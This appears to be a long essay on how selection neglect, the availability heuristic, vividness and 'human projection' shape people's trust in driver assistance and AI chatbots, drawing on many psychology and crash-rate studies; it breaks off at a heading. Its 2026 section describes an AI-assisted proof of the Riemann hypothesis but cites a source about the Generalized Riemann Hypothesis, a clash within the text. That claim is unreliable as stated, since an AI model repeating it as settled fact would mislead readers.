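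Legal disputes between strangers provide a cleaner test than welfare, because people have feelings about welfare and an attitude has no correct value to compare it with. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of six court cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other participants who had read both sides' arguments. Some students read only one side's arguments and were repeatedly told so. The arguments contained no new facts, so a student could have guessed most of what the other side would say.

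Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to nearly 5. The students with half the evidence were also slightly more confident. In the written version, they gave a range of 10.4 votes around their best guess, compared with 11.1 for those who had seen everything. A consistent story seems to make people confident even when it is consistent only because half of it is missing, as it is in a run of clips that shows only successes.

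The error was fairly easy to reduce. In the last experiment, half of the students first rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be. This cut the gap between the one-sided groups from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average they rated the missing side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read, so the students who gave no rating had probably just not thought much about the missing side, rather than dismissed it.

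In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) came to a similar conclusion using numbers instead of arguments, so people's errors could be measured exactly. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers that agreed with this guess and hid most or all of those that did not. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

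In one round the first number was 150, and the computer went on to show 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden ones must both be below 100, so they are worth 70 each on average, and the best estimate is

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

A control group saw the same four numbers with the two 70s added, and their mean estimate was 109.8. Participants who had to work out the 70s gave a mean estimate of 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the numbers they could see.

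People differed widely around this halfway figure. Many were usually close to correct, but 51 of the 224 people in three versions of the task gave answers that ignored the hidden numbers more often than any other kind. Even they did so in only 3.4 of their eight estimates on average. Six rounds of practice, with the true answer revealed each time, did not reduce this neglect. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. Enke also ran a version in which the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no bias to correct for, and many people still just averaged the visible ones. He infers that for many participants the missing information never came to mind. A reminder should not have helped so much if their difficulty had been in calculating how to correct for the hidden numbers.

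*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) uses a closer parallel to product clips, an investment game in which participants could learn from other people's outcomes. Participants showed strong selection neglect, which got worse when the other people were more sophisticated. This makes sense if skilled investors mainly choose good projects, because their visible results then make projects in general look better.

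*The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) argues that people do reason statistically in some circumstances. If a man says he can't understand why all nine of his grandchildren are boys, the remark sounds sensible. It would sound odd if he had only three grandchildren, because people can see that three boys could easily be chance. The paper reports that such reasoning was more likely when the sampling process was clear, and that training in statistics also encouraged it.

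Viewers on a video site don't know how many hazards the cars met, what proportion of saves people post or how many takes a company filmed before a demonstration worked. The participants in Bonn knew the exact sampling rule and many still ignored it, so viewers of clips seem unlikely to do much better. But people have long experience of advertising and may be more suspicious of a company's video than of a computer that shows them numbers. Memory can add another error, because people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic).

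### Crash rates and what to compare them with

Better evidence is the rate of all failures per distance driven, compared with the rate for human drivers in similar conditions.

The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, come closest to this. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo trips up to January 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat to human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99). They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, though this estimate is less precise because there were very few such crashes.

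The researchers worked for Waymo, so their findings should be treated with care. But the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so it cannot leave out the embarrassing ones, and outsiders can check the count. By the standard of Kalra and Paddock's table, the taxis drove easily far enough to support conclusions about injuries, but only about a fifth of the 275 million miles required for conclusions about deaths. The study therefore could not show whether the taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do.

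Tesla's own figures come from far more driving but are harder to interpret. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, and one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas without it. Its figure for all American vehicles was one crash for every 702,000 miles or so. These figures appear to make a driver using Autopilot nine times safer than average.

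Critics have disputed this comparison on several grounds. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, whereas the national figure covers crashes reported to the police, many of which are too minor to set off either. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their owners differ from the average driver. Contrary to a common suspicion, a driver taking over at the last moment does not remove a crash from the count, because Tesla says it includes crashes in which Autopilot switched off within five seconds of the impact.

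In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, Noah Goodall (2023) tried to estimate how much differences in roads and drivers affect Tesla's crash figures. Tesla's earlier reports had implied that crashes were 43 per cent less frequent with Autopilot than in Teslas using only simpler driver assistance. After Goodall adjusted for the larger share of freeway driving on Autopilot, the advantage fell to 10 per cent. Adjusting for drivers' ages raised the reported crash rates by a further 11 per cent. These corrections are rough because Tesla had not published enough data, so Goodall had to use data on other people's driving. They do not show that Autopilot is dangerous, but they remove most of its apparent advantage.

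Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure the driver and the system together. An attentive driver can have an excellent record in a car whose system often fails. If she stops watching the road because of that record, her future record will reflect how often the system fails on its own.

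## Why memorable events sway judgements of frequency

Drivers deciding how closely to watch the road are more likely to go by what they remember than to look up crash rates, and a swerve around a truck is easier to remember than a quiet commute. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic.

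The shortcut usually works, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. People are also good at sensing how much they could recall. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's ten studies, participants had seven seconds to estimate how many examples of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across the categories, the average estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers people actually produced. The shortcut can mislead when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

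### The lists of famous names

Tversky and Kahneman recorded four lists of 39 names and played them to participants at one name every two seconds. Two lists contained 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two contained 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Nixon counted as very famous, and Lana Turner and Senator William Fulbright as less famous. After listening, some participants wrote down every name they could remember, while others said whether the list had contained more men or more women.

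The first group recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names, but 8.4 of the 20 others. In the second group, 80 of 99 people wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

These participants had the full list of names, so selection neglect can't explain their mistake, which arose in memory. A driver could make the same mistake about her car even if she had seen all its saves and failures.

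The recall figures give a rough idea of how large the mistake might be. Participants remembered about 65 per cent of the famous names and 42 per cent of the others, so famous names were roughly 1.5 times as likely to be remembered. The invented Model B handles 90 per cent of its hazards, which means nine saves for every failure. If its owner remembered saves 1.5 times as well as failures, and judged by the proportions she remembered, she would put its failure rate at about 7 per cent instead of 10. If she remembered failures 1.5 times as well, she would put it at about 14 per cent. Either error is much smaller than the one she would make by treating a month of chosen clips as a random sample.

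In another study, participants judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K as the third letter as words that begin with K. But words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of 152 people chose first place for most of the consonants. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause of such errors.

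Tversky and Kahneman applied the same idea to events that people imagine rather than remember. Someone might judge a politician's chance of defeat by thinking of ways he could lose support. A person who has watched Joshua Brown's clip can easily picture a car swerving away from a truck. She will find it much harder to picture a braking system that doesn't look for trailers lying across the road, unless somebody has told her that such systems exist.

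### Ease of recall and the number of examples

The famous-names result has two possible explanations. Participants may have noticed that the famous names came to mind easily and taken this as a sign that there were many of them. Or they may have recalled more of the famous names and based their judgement on how many they recalled. The second explanation would make the heuristic rather trivial, since everyone has to judge by what comes to mind.

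Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested the effect of the number of examples people recall against the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked 40 students at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or the same number on which they had behaved unassertively. Students could recall six fairly easily but found it hard to recall twelve. They then rated their own assertiveness on a scale from 1 to 10. If they went by the number of examples, those who had described 12 assertive acts should have rated themselves the most assertive.

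| Examples described | Mean rating after assertive examples | Mean rating after unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students asked for 12 examples of their own assertiveness felt less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they were not very assertive. With so few students, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it reappeared more clearly among 158 students at a teachers' college. Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether the longer lists were padded with weak examples. Independent judges rated the last two examples on a selection of the lists, and those from the long lists were at least as good as those from the short ones.

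In a third experiment, participants could blame the difficulty of recall on music that was playing while they worked, and ease of recall stopped affecting their ratings. A viewer who realises that she remembers a clip of a rescue because everybody shared it has a similar reason to disregard how easily it comes to mind.

Psychologists have since repeated the comparison between recalling few and many examples hundreds of times. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect. They calculated that a bias towards publishing positive results could account for up to a third of it. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must contribute. People who struggle to find a twelfth example may, for instance, start thinking of counterexamples.

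If people also judge machines by how easily examples come to mind, a single famous rescue could improve a system's reputation more than a long list of rescues. A driver asked to name one time her car saved her may feel reassured if she thinks of one immediately. If she is asked for twelve and can recall only four, she may begin to doubt the car, even though four rescues are better evidence than one.

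### Causes of death and the news

People learn about real dangers over a lifetime and from many sources, unlike the lists of names used in the laboratory. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied what Americans knew about 41 causes of death. They presented the causes in 106 pairs to 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group whose members the researchers considered among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants chose the more likely cause and estimated how many times more likely it was.

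People could generally tell which of two causes of death was more common when one was at least twice as common as the other. But some of their mistakes were large. Strokes killed 85 per cent more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents were 25 times as common as strokes. They also ranked tornadoes above asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many people.

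Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people overestimated the frequency of dramatic deaths because such deaths are memorable and heavily reported. In the newspaper they analysed, homicides appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. Participants did no better when they were told about these biases and asked to avoid them. A reminder did help in Enke's experiment with hidden numbers, where participants knew the rule for hiding the numbers and could work out the correction. Someone who knows only that newspapers exaggerate homicide doesn't know how far to adjust.

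This work is weaker evidence that the news distorts people's sense of danger than textbooks often suggest when they cite it as proof. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original estimates together with two later sets, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave too much space to dramatic deaths, but people overestimated those deaths in the same way only in the American data. Combined, the data were moderate evidence that people misjudged dramatic and undramatic deaths alike.

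The number of deaths of each kind that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur expressed the evidence as Bayes factors, which can be read like likelihood ratios. The combined data favoured a link with these personal examples by about 120 to 1, and favoured no link with media coverage by about 6 to 1. The three data sets included only 204 people in total, and Pachur had to work with group averages, which can conceal differences between individuals. But the result suggests that people still judge by the examples they remember and give less weight to those they know only from the news.

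A neighbour's story about her car might then affect people more than a clip with millions of views. But the comparison with causes of death may not hold here. Almost everyone knows somebody who has died of heart disease, while far fewer people know anyone saved by a car or a chatbot. People without personal examples may rely on those in the news.

### Whether vivid information persuades more

Vividness is the concrete, emotional or pictorial quality of a piece of information, regardless of what it proves. Many advertisers and health campaigners assume that vivid messages persuade better. When the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982, they concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote this verdict and describe the conflicting research that followed.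 Vivid messages worked better in some experiments, made no difference in others, and backfired in a few, perhaps because the striking details distracted people from the argument. One group of researchers called the effect an illusion because their participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, although these messages changed their attitudes no more than plain ones did.

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. With an effect of 0.31, a random person who received the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who received the plain one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. When they removed the most extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes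 and 0.22 for intentions.

Even these estimates may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect without giving the averages, and such omissions push the overall estimate upwards. They judged publication bias unlikely because their test for it was not significant, but the result was close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Taylor and Thompson were right to doubt that vividness has a large and dependable effect, though a small one probably exists.

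Two of the more detailed results are relevant to rescue clips. Vividness had more effect on attitudes when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. It also had more effect in studies whose participants remembered more of the message, as the availability heuristic would predict. But only eight of the studies of attitudes and four of the studies of intentions had measured memory.

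### Stories against statistics

A rescue clip is more vivid than a crash rate, but it shows one case while the rate covers thousands, so someone who knows both should give nearly all the weight to the rate. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed 61 papers to find out when people give more weight to the anecdote instead. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, as they tend to be when a threat is severe, concerns health or affects them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or the consequences fell on other people.

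A story about a chatbot that detected a disease meets all three conditions for anecdotes to outweigh statistics if the reader has worrying symptoms. Readers of a story about a chatbot that found a mistake in a stranger's tax return would probably give more weight to an error rate, because that story meets none of the conditions. The same person might therefore weigh evidence sensibly when choosing accounting software but badly when deciding whether to call a doctor.

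Whether statistics or stories have more influence also depends on what researchers measure. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, examined research on health campaigns and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, also found that stories about the environment raised people's intentions to act and their sense of risk, and that video increased the effect on perceived risk.

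A person who has seen both a crash rate and a clip might therefore give the right failure rate in a survey and still be more willing to let the car drive. Similarly, Dillon and Tinsley's participants could feel safer after a near miss without changing their estimate of the danger.

The average effect of a story on persuasion is small. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (a 2015 meta-analysis) combines 25 studies with 9,330 participants and reports a correlation of 0.063 between receiving a story and being persuaded, or about 0.4 per cent of the variation between people. Stories had a significant effect in audio or video but not in print, so a dashcam clip may be more persuasive than a newspaper's account of the same event.

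Stories may have a more lasting advantage in memory. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, has published a summary of an experiment in which participants received stories or statistics about various products. The more products they had to track, the further their memory for statistics fell behind their memory for stories. But stories lost this advantage when participants had seen many similar ones, which interfered with each other in memory. Participants also recalled statistics more easily when they came with some context. A person could therefore remember the first rescue clip she sees for years, but may have trouble telling later clips apart once she has seen dozens.

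### Failures that a user has never met

People can come to trust a system too much without seeing any clip, because it may not have failed while they were using it. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Some participants read a description of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Others had no description and sampled the outcomes by pressing buttons on a screen. People who read the description tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who sampled tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

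Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a system fails once in 100 uses and 1,000 people have each used it 30 times. The probability of 30 uses without a failure is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, so about 740 of these people have never seen it fail. The other 260 have seen at least one failure in 30 uses, which is more than three times the true rate. The observed failure rate is still correct when averaged over all 1,000 people.

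All 740 may have reasoned carefully about what they saw, and they go wrong only if they forget that 30 uses are weak evidence.

This appears to contradict the research on causes of death, in which Americans overestimated how often tornadoes and other rare events kill people. The results differ because people learn about the events in different ways. Millions can hear about a tornado that kills one family through the news, whereas a user who relies on her own experience has no failure to recall until one happens to her. People learn about AI systems in both ways, so someone who has only read about a system may give a rare failure too much weight, while someone who uses it every day may not think of it at all.

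Brown had driven many miles without incident, so it is hard to tell how much his rescue added to his trust. A survey would have the same problem if it found that fans of rescue clips look away from the road more often. Those fans may also have driven further without trouble, and the clips might have had no effect.

### The argument from memory to overtrust

Availability could lead from publicised saves to overtrust through three steps:

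1. People find it easier to recall a system's saves than its failures.
2. The easier they find it to recall saves, the more reliable they judge the system to be.
3. The more reliable they judge it to be, the more they rely on it.

The first premise will be true of only some people. Companies and enthusiasts publicise rescues, but reporters publicise crashes, and bad news may be more memorable than good news. Brown is now much better known for his death than for his rescue. Most successes, such as a car slowing gently behind a van, are also too dull to remember. A researcher could test this premise cheaply by asking owners and non-owners to write down every incident they can remember involving a particular system.

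The second premise rests on good evidence, but none of it comes from studies of AI. Tversky and Kahneman tested it with names and letters, and Schwarz and colleagues tested it with students' opinions of themselves. These studies also didn't measure judgements of reliability, which a driver needs to make. Reliability is a proportion, so a person convinced that saves are frequent could still suspect that failures are too. And if people discount what they know only from the media, as Pachur's results suggest, a viral save may come to mind instantly but have little effect on their judgement.

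The research on automation that Lee and See reviewed supports the third premise, although trust is only one of the things that affect reliance.

Even if all three premises hold, they imply only that people will rely on AI more, which does not always mean they rely on it too much. A man who believes that automatic braking never works will have a more accurate view if a memorable save changes his mind. Whether people end up trusting a system too much depends on how much they trusted it before and how good it is.

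The total effect could also be much weaker than any single step. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.3, which would be respectable in psychology, and nothing else connects recall to reliance. The correlation between how easily people recall saves and how much they rely on the system would then be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. An effect of that size would be impossible to notice in one driver and hard to detect in a survey of a thousand, though it could still matter across millions of cars.

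A more direct test would randomly assign people to watch a clip of a genuine save, a clip of an uneventful drive in the same car, or no clip. They would then use the system in a driving simulator while the experimenter recorded how often they looked away from the road. Afterwards, they would be asked which incidents they remembered and how often they thought the system failed. If the clip made no difference to how often they looked away, their answers would help show whether it had also failed to affect their memory or their estimates. The simulation would include some hazards the system could not handle, to test whether people who had watched the save were slower to take over.

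## From one impressive feat to general competence

People can also overtrust a system for reasons that don't involve memory. Someone who watches an AI do one very hard thing may conclude that it can do easier things too, but an AI that solves an olympiad problem may still fail to add fractions. The inference is usually correct when applied to people, since a student who can solve the problem can almost certainly add fractions.

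Joshua Brown's clip could prompt the same reasoning. A human driver needs good reflexes to swerve away from a truck in time, and viewers might assume that a driver with good reflexes would also notice a trailer across the road. Nobody has measured whether viewers of the clip thought this way, but people have made similar inferences in experiments with mathematics questions and chatbots.

### Judging ability by difficulty

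Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. In their model, people who judge somebody's performance assume that each person has a single level of ability, that more able people do better on every task, and that everybody does worse on harder ones. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions when they estimate pupils' proficiency.

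Suppose a strong student solves 98 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 per cent and 10 per cent. A teacher sees a single result without knowing which student it came from.

| Result | Probability if strong | Probability if weak | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 to 1 for strong |
| Solves an easy problem | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.2 to 1 for strong |
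| Fails a hard problem | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 to 1 for weak |
| Fails an easy problem | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 to 1 for weak |

The teacher learns most from a hard success or an easy failure, and she is right to react strongly to both. The trouble starts when she applies the same table to a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for an AI as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI,

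where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). If the two difficulties differ and λ is above 0, she will misjudge which tasks the AI can do.

### Predicting ChatGPT's marks

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each question was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same questions to the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which answered 82 per cent correctly. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so how easy people found a question did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

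The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers, and could earn money for accuracy, assumed otherwise. On average, they gave it about a 90 per cent chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65 per cent for the hardest. They therefore trusted it too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. A separate group of 222 people predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their predictions depended on difficulty about twice as strongly. Participants seem either to have only partly assumed that questions hard for people are hard for ChatGPT, or to have thought that machines are better at mathematics in general.

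The next stage tested what people learn from a single result. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance on a hard question, saw whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. A success raised their estimates more if the question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. In the regression, a success on one of the hardest questions raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference between easy and hard questions was only about 5 points. For *Human learning about AI performance*, Raux (2023) registered predictions of both effects before the experiment, rather than choosing them to fit the data.

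But Raux asked participants to update their estimates only for hard questions. The experiment therefore shows that one hard success makes people expect another, perhaps partly because the two questions seem alike. Raux did not test whether a hard success also raises expectations for easy questions, because people already gave ChatGPT more than a 90 per cent chance of getting those right, so their estimates had little room to rise. For easy tasks, an impressive feat may matter less than the confidence people already have.

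### What reduced over-adoption

A wrong belief matters more if experience doesn't correct it. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. People solved 78 per cent of the grade-school problems and 23 per cent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. Participants then chose whether a person or the AI should do ten more problems of each type.

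| Final choice | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Expected total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| The AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do the easy ones, the AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

In the model, someone who projects fully never settles on the best choice. If the AI beats people on hard problems, she infers that it has more ability than they do and must beat them on easy problems too, so she gives it every problem.

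Dreyfuss and Raux tried to weaken projection by changing how they presented the AI. One group saw "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose sample answers appeared as if somebody were typing them. The other saw a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to people. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent gave the AI everything, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. A smaller share made the best choice with Morgan (55 per cent) than with the black box (73 per cent).

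These groups had only 59 and 58 members. An earlier, larger sample showed the same fall in the number who gave the AI everything, but no rise in the number who chose best. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample misjudged which problems people find hard, because the instructions did not mention school levels. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, though this did not account for the whole difference.

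Some who gave the AI everything may not have been projecting. If a participant gave half of the 30 easy problems to the AI and half to the people, the AI would do at least as well as the people by luck about 30 per cent of the time. Luck should affect both groups about equally, so it does not explain the gap between them well. Over-adoption also did less harm here than refusing to use the AI at all, losing participants 1.2 problems in 20 compared with 4.3.

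### Silly mistakes and undertrust

Projection can also make people trust a good system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to answers that people have checked, so its advice is sound but sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

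The 905 participants, who were parents or hoped to become parents, read five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half of the participants saw useless answers that were mistakes a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw stranger mistakes. Other parents had rated both sets as equally unhelpful. Trust fell 75 per cent further after the strange mistakes, and 39 per cent of that group then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Only about 6 people (1.3 per cent) in the strange-mistake group used it over the next three weeks, compared with about 15 (3.3 per cent) in the other. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes put some parents off a tool that could have helped them.

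A more recent experiment found less evidence of this in people's behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the right to use the AI on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the AI succeeded. Those who had seen it fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail at complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

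Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's general opinion of AI slightly more, so their attitudes may have shifted without a measurable change in reliance. Participants also saw a summary of the errors before bidding, and the pattern was easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine whose weaknesses are unlike a human's, as they do with calculators, if they can see clearly where those weaknesses are.

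### When the better model does worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined a much wider range of subjects. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed AI would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that turns what a person has seen an AI do into what she expects it to do elsewhere.

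For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. They might infer from a correct physics answer that the AI could do elementary mathematics, but not that it knew Japanese literature. After seeing one feat, then, people do not usually infer that an AI is good at everything, only at things that seem related. Some of these inferences were wrong. In one example, people who saw a model correctly answer a question about consumer spending became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

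Developers usually score a model on a fixed set of questions. But if people choose what to give it, its performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)),

where the sum runs over all questions x. The term h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x, given what people believe about model f, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user tries out the first model, sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it scores 1. She sees the second do advanced calculus, decides that it can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of the three subjects. It scores

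⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔.

The second model is at least as good on every question, yet a third of the answers she gets from it are wrong. If she has 100 questions in each subject, the first model gives her 100 right answers, and the second gives her 200 right and 100 wrong. The first is better for her only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it could with medical advice.

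Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared eight models, the best of which was GPT-4. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best for a user who delegates whenever she thinks success is more likely than failure. They fitted it worst for a user who delegates only when she is at least 99 per cent sure, because people became too confident in it. This reversal is fairly weak evidence, since the models' scores for the cautious user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations came from a statistical model trained on the survey, not directly from people. All eight AI models are now obsolete, but the survey measured how people generalise from what they see, and new models do not automatically change that.

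### Uneven abilities in 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

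The same month, the research group Epoch AI published its tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Some of this contrast would not surprise someone who judged the AI as they would a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) includes graphic design among Epoch's tasks, and few great mathematicians are good graphic designers. But the tasks also include planning research projects, which most people would expect of someone who had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof also has to succeed only once, and a computer can check it, whereas an employee's work has to be good nearly every time, and often only another person can judge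 it.

Abilities can also differ between more closely related subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software, behind a rival's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks its successor first overall on a test of 11 professional fields but describes it as poor at software engineering. These are comparisons with other leading models, so a user who inferred from the mathematics record that GPT-6 Astra could program well would have been right, and would have been wrong only if she also assumed it was the best choice for programming.

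Researchers often call such abilities jagged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick described Claude Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI", meaning an artificial general intelligence with gaps. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it fails. Ann, the imaginary driver, had this problem with her car.

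### Whether projection is still a mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Somebody who knows little about an AI has to base her expectations on something, and human performance is what she knows best. Learning about each task separately would take much longer and might delay her use of a helpful tool. Projection is a better shortcut the more closely the tasks that are hard for the AI match those that are hard for people.

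The match between what people find hard and what AI finds hard may be closer than the school mathematics questions suggest. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from the results of many models, and reports that these estimates align with how long the tasks take people. Both findings can be true, because the mathematics experiment used only questions from school tests, and a correlation that is strong over a wide range of difficulty can vanish within a narrow one. Projection may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether an AI can do a five-minute job or a five-day one, but a poor guide to which of two five-minute jobs it will get wrong.

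*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) takes a less favourable view of people's intuitions about AI. It describes them as very inaccurate because current systems lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, such as noticing and correcting one's own mistakes. On this view, better average scores would not be enough to make it safe to infer general competence from one feat, because the remaining failures would still occur where people don't expect them.

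The same mistake does less harm as models improve. Suppose an office manager gives an AI 1,000 easy tasks, it fails one in five, and she checks a random half of its work. She misses 100 errors. A better model fails one in 50, but she has read about its famous proof and stops checking. She now misses 20 errors, so she is better off despite wrongly believing that it never fails. If her confidence also leads her to give it 10,000 tasks, she misses 200. That would still be an improvement if she and her staff would have made 300 errors doing the work themselves.

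## Whether successes or failures move trust more

People hear about an AI system's failures as well as its rescues, and there are good reasons to think the failures affect their trust more. If so, one publicised crash could undo the effect of many rescue clips, and people might end up trusting such systems too little.

### Why bad news might win

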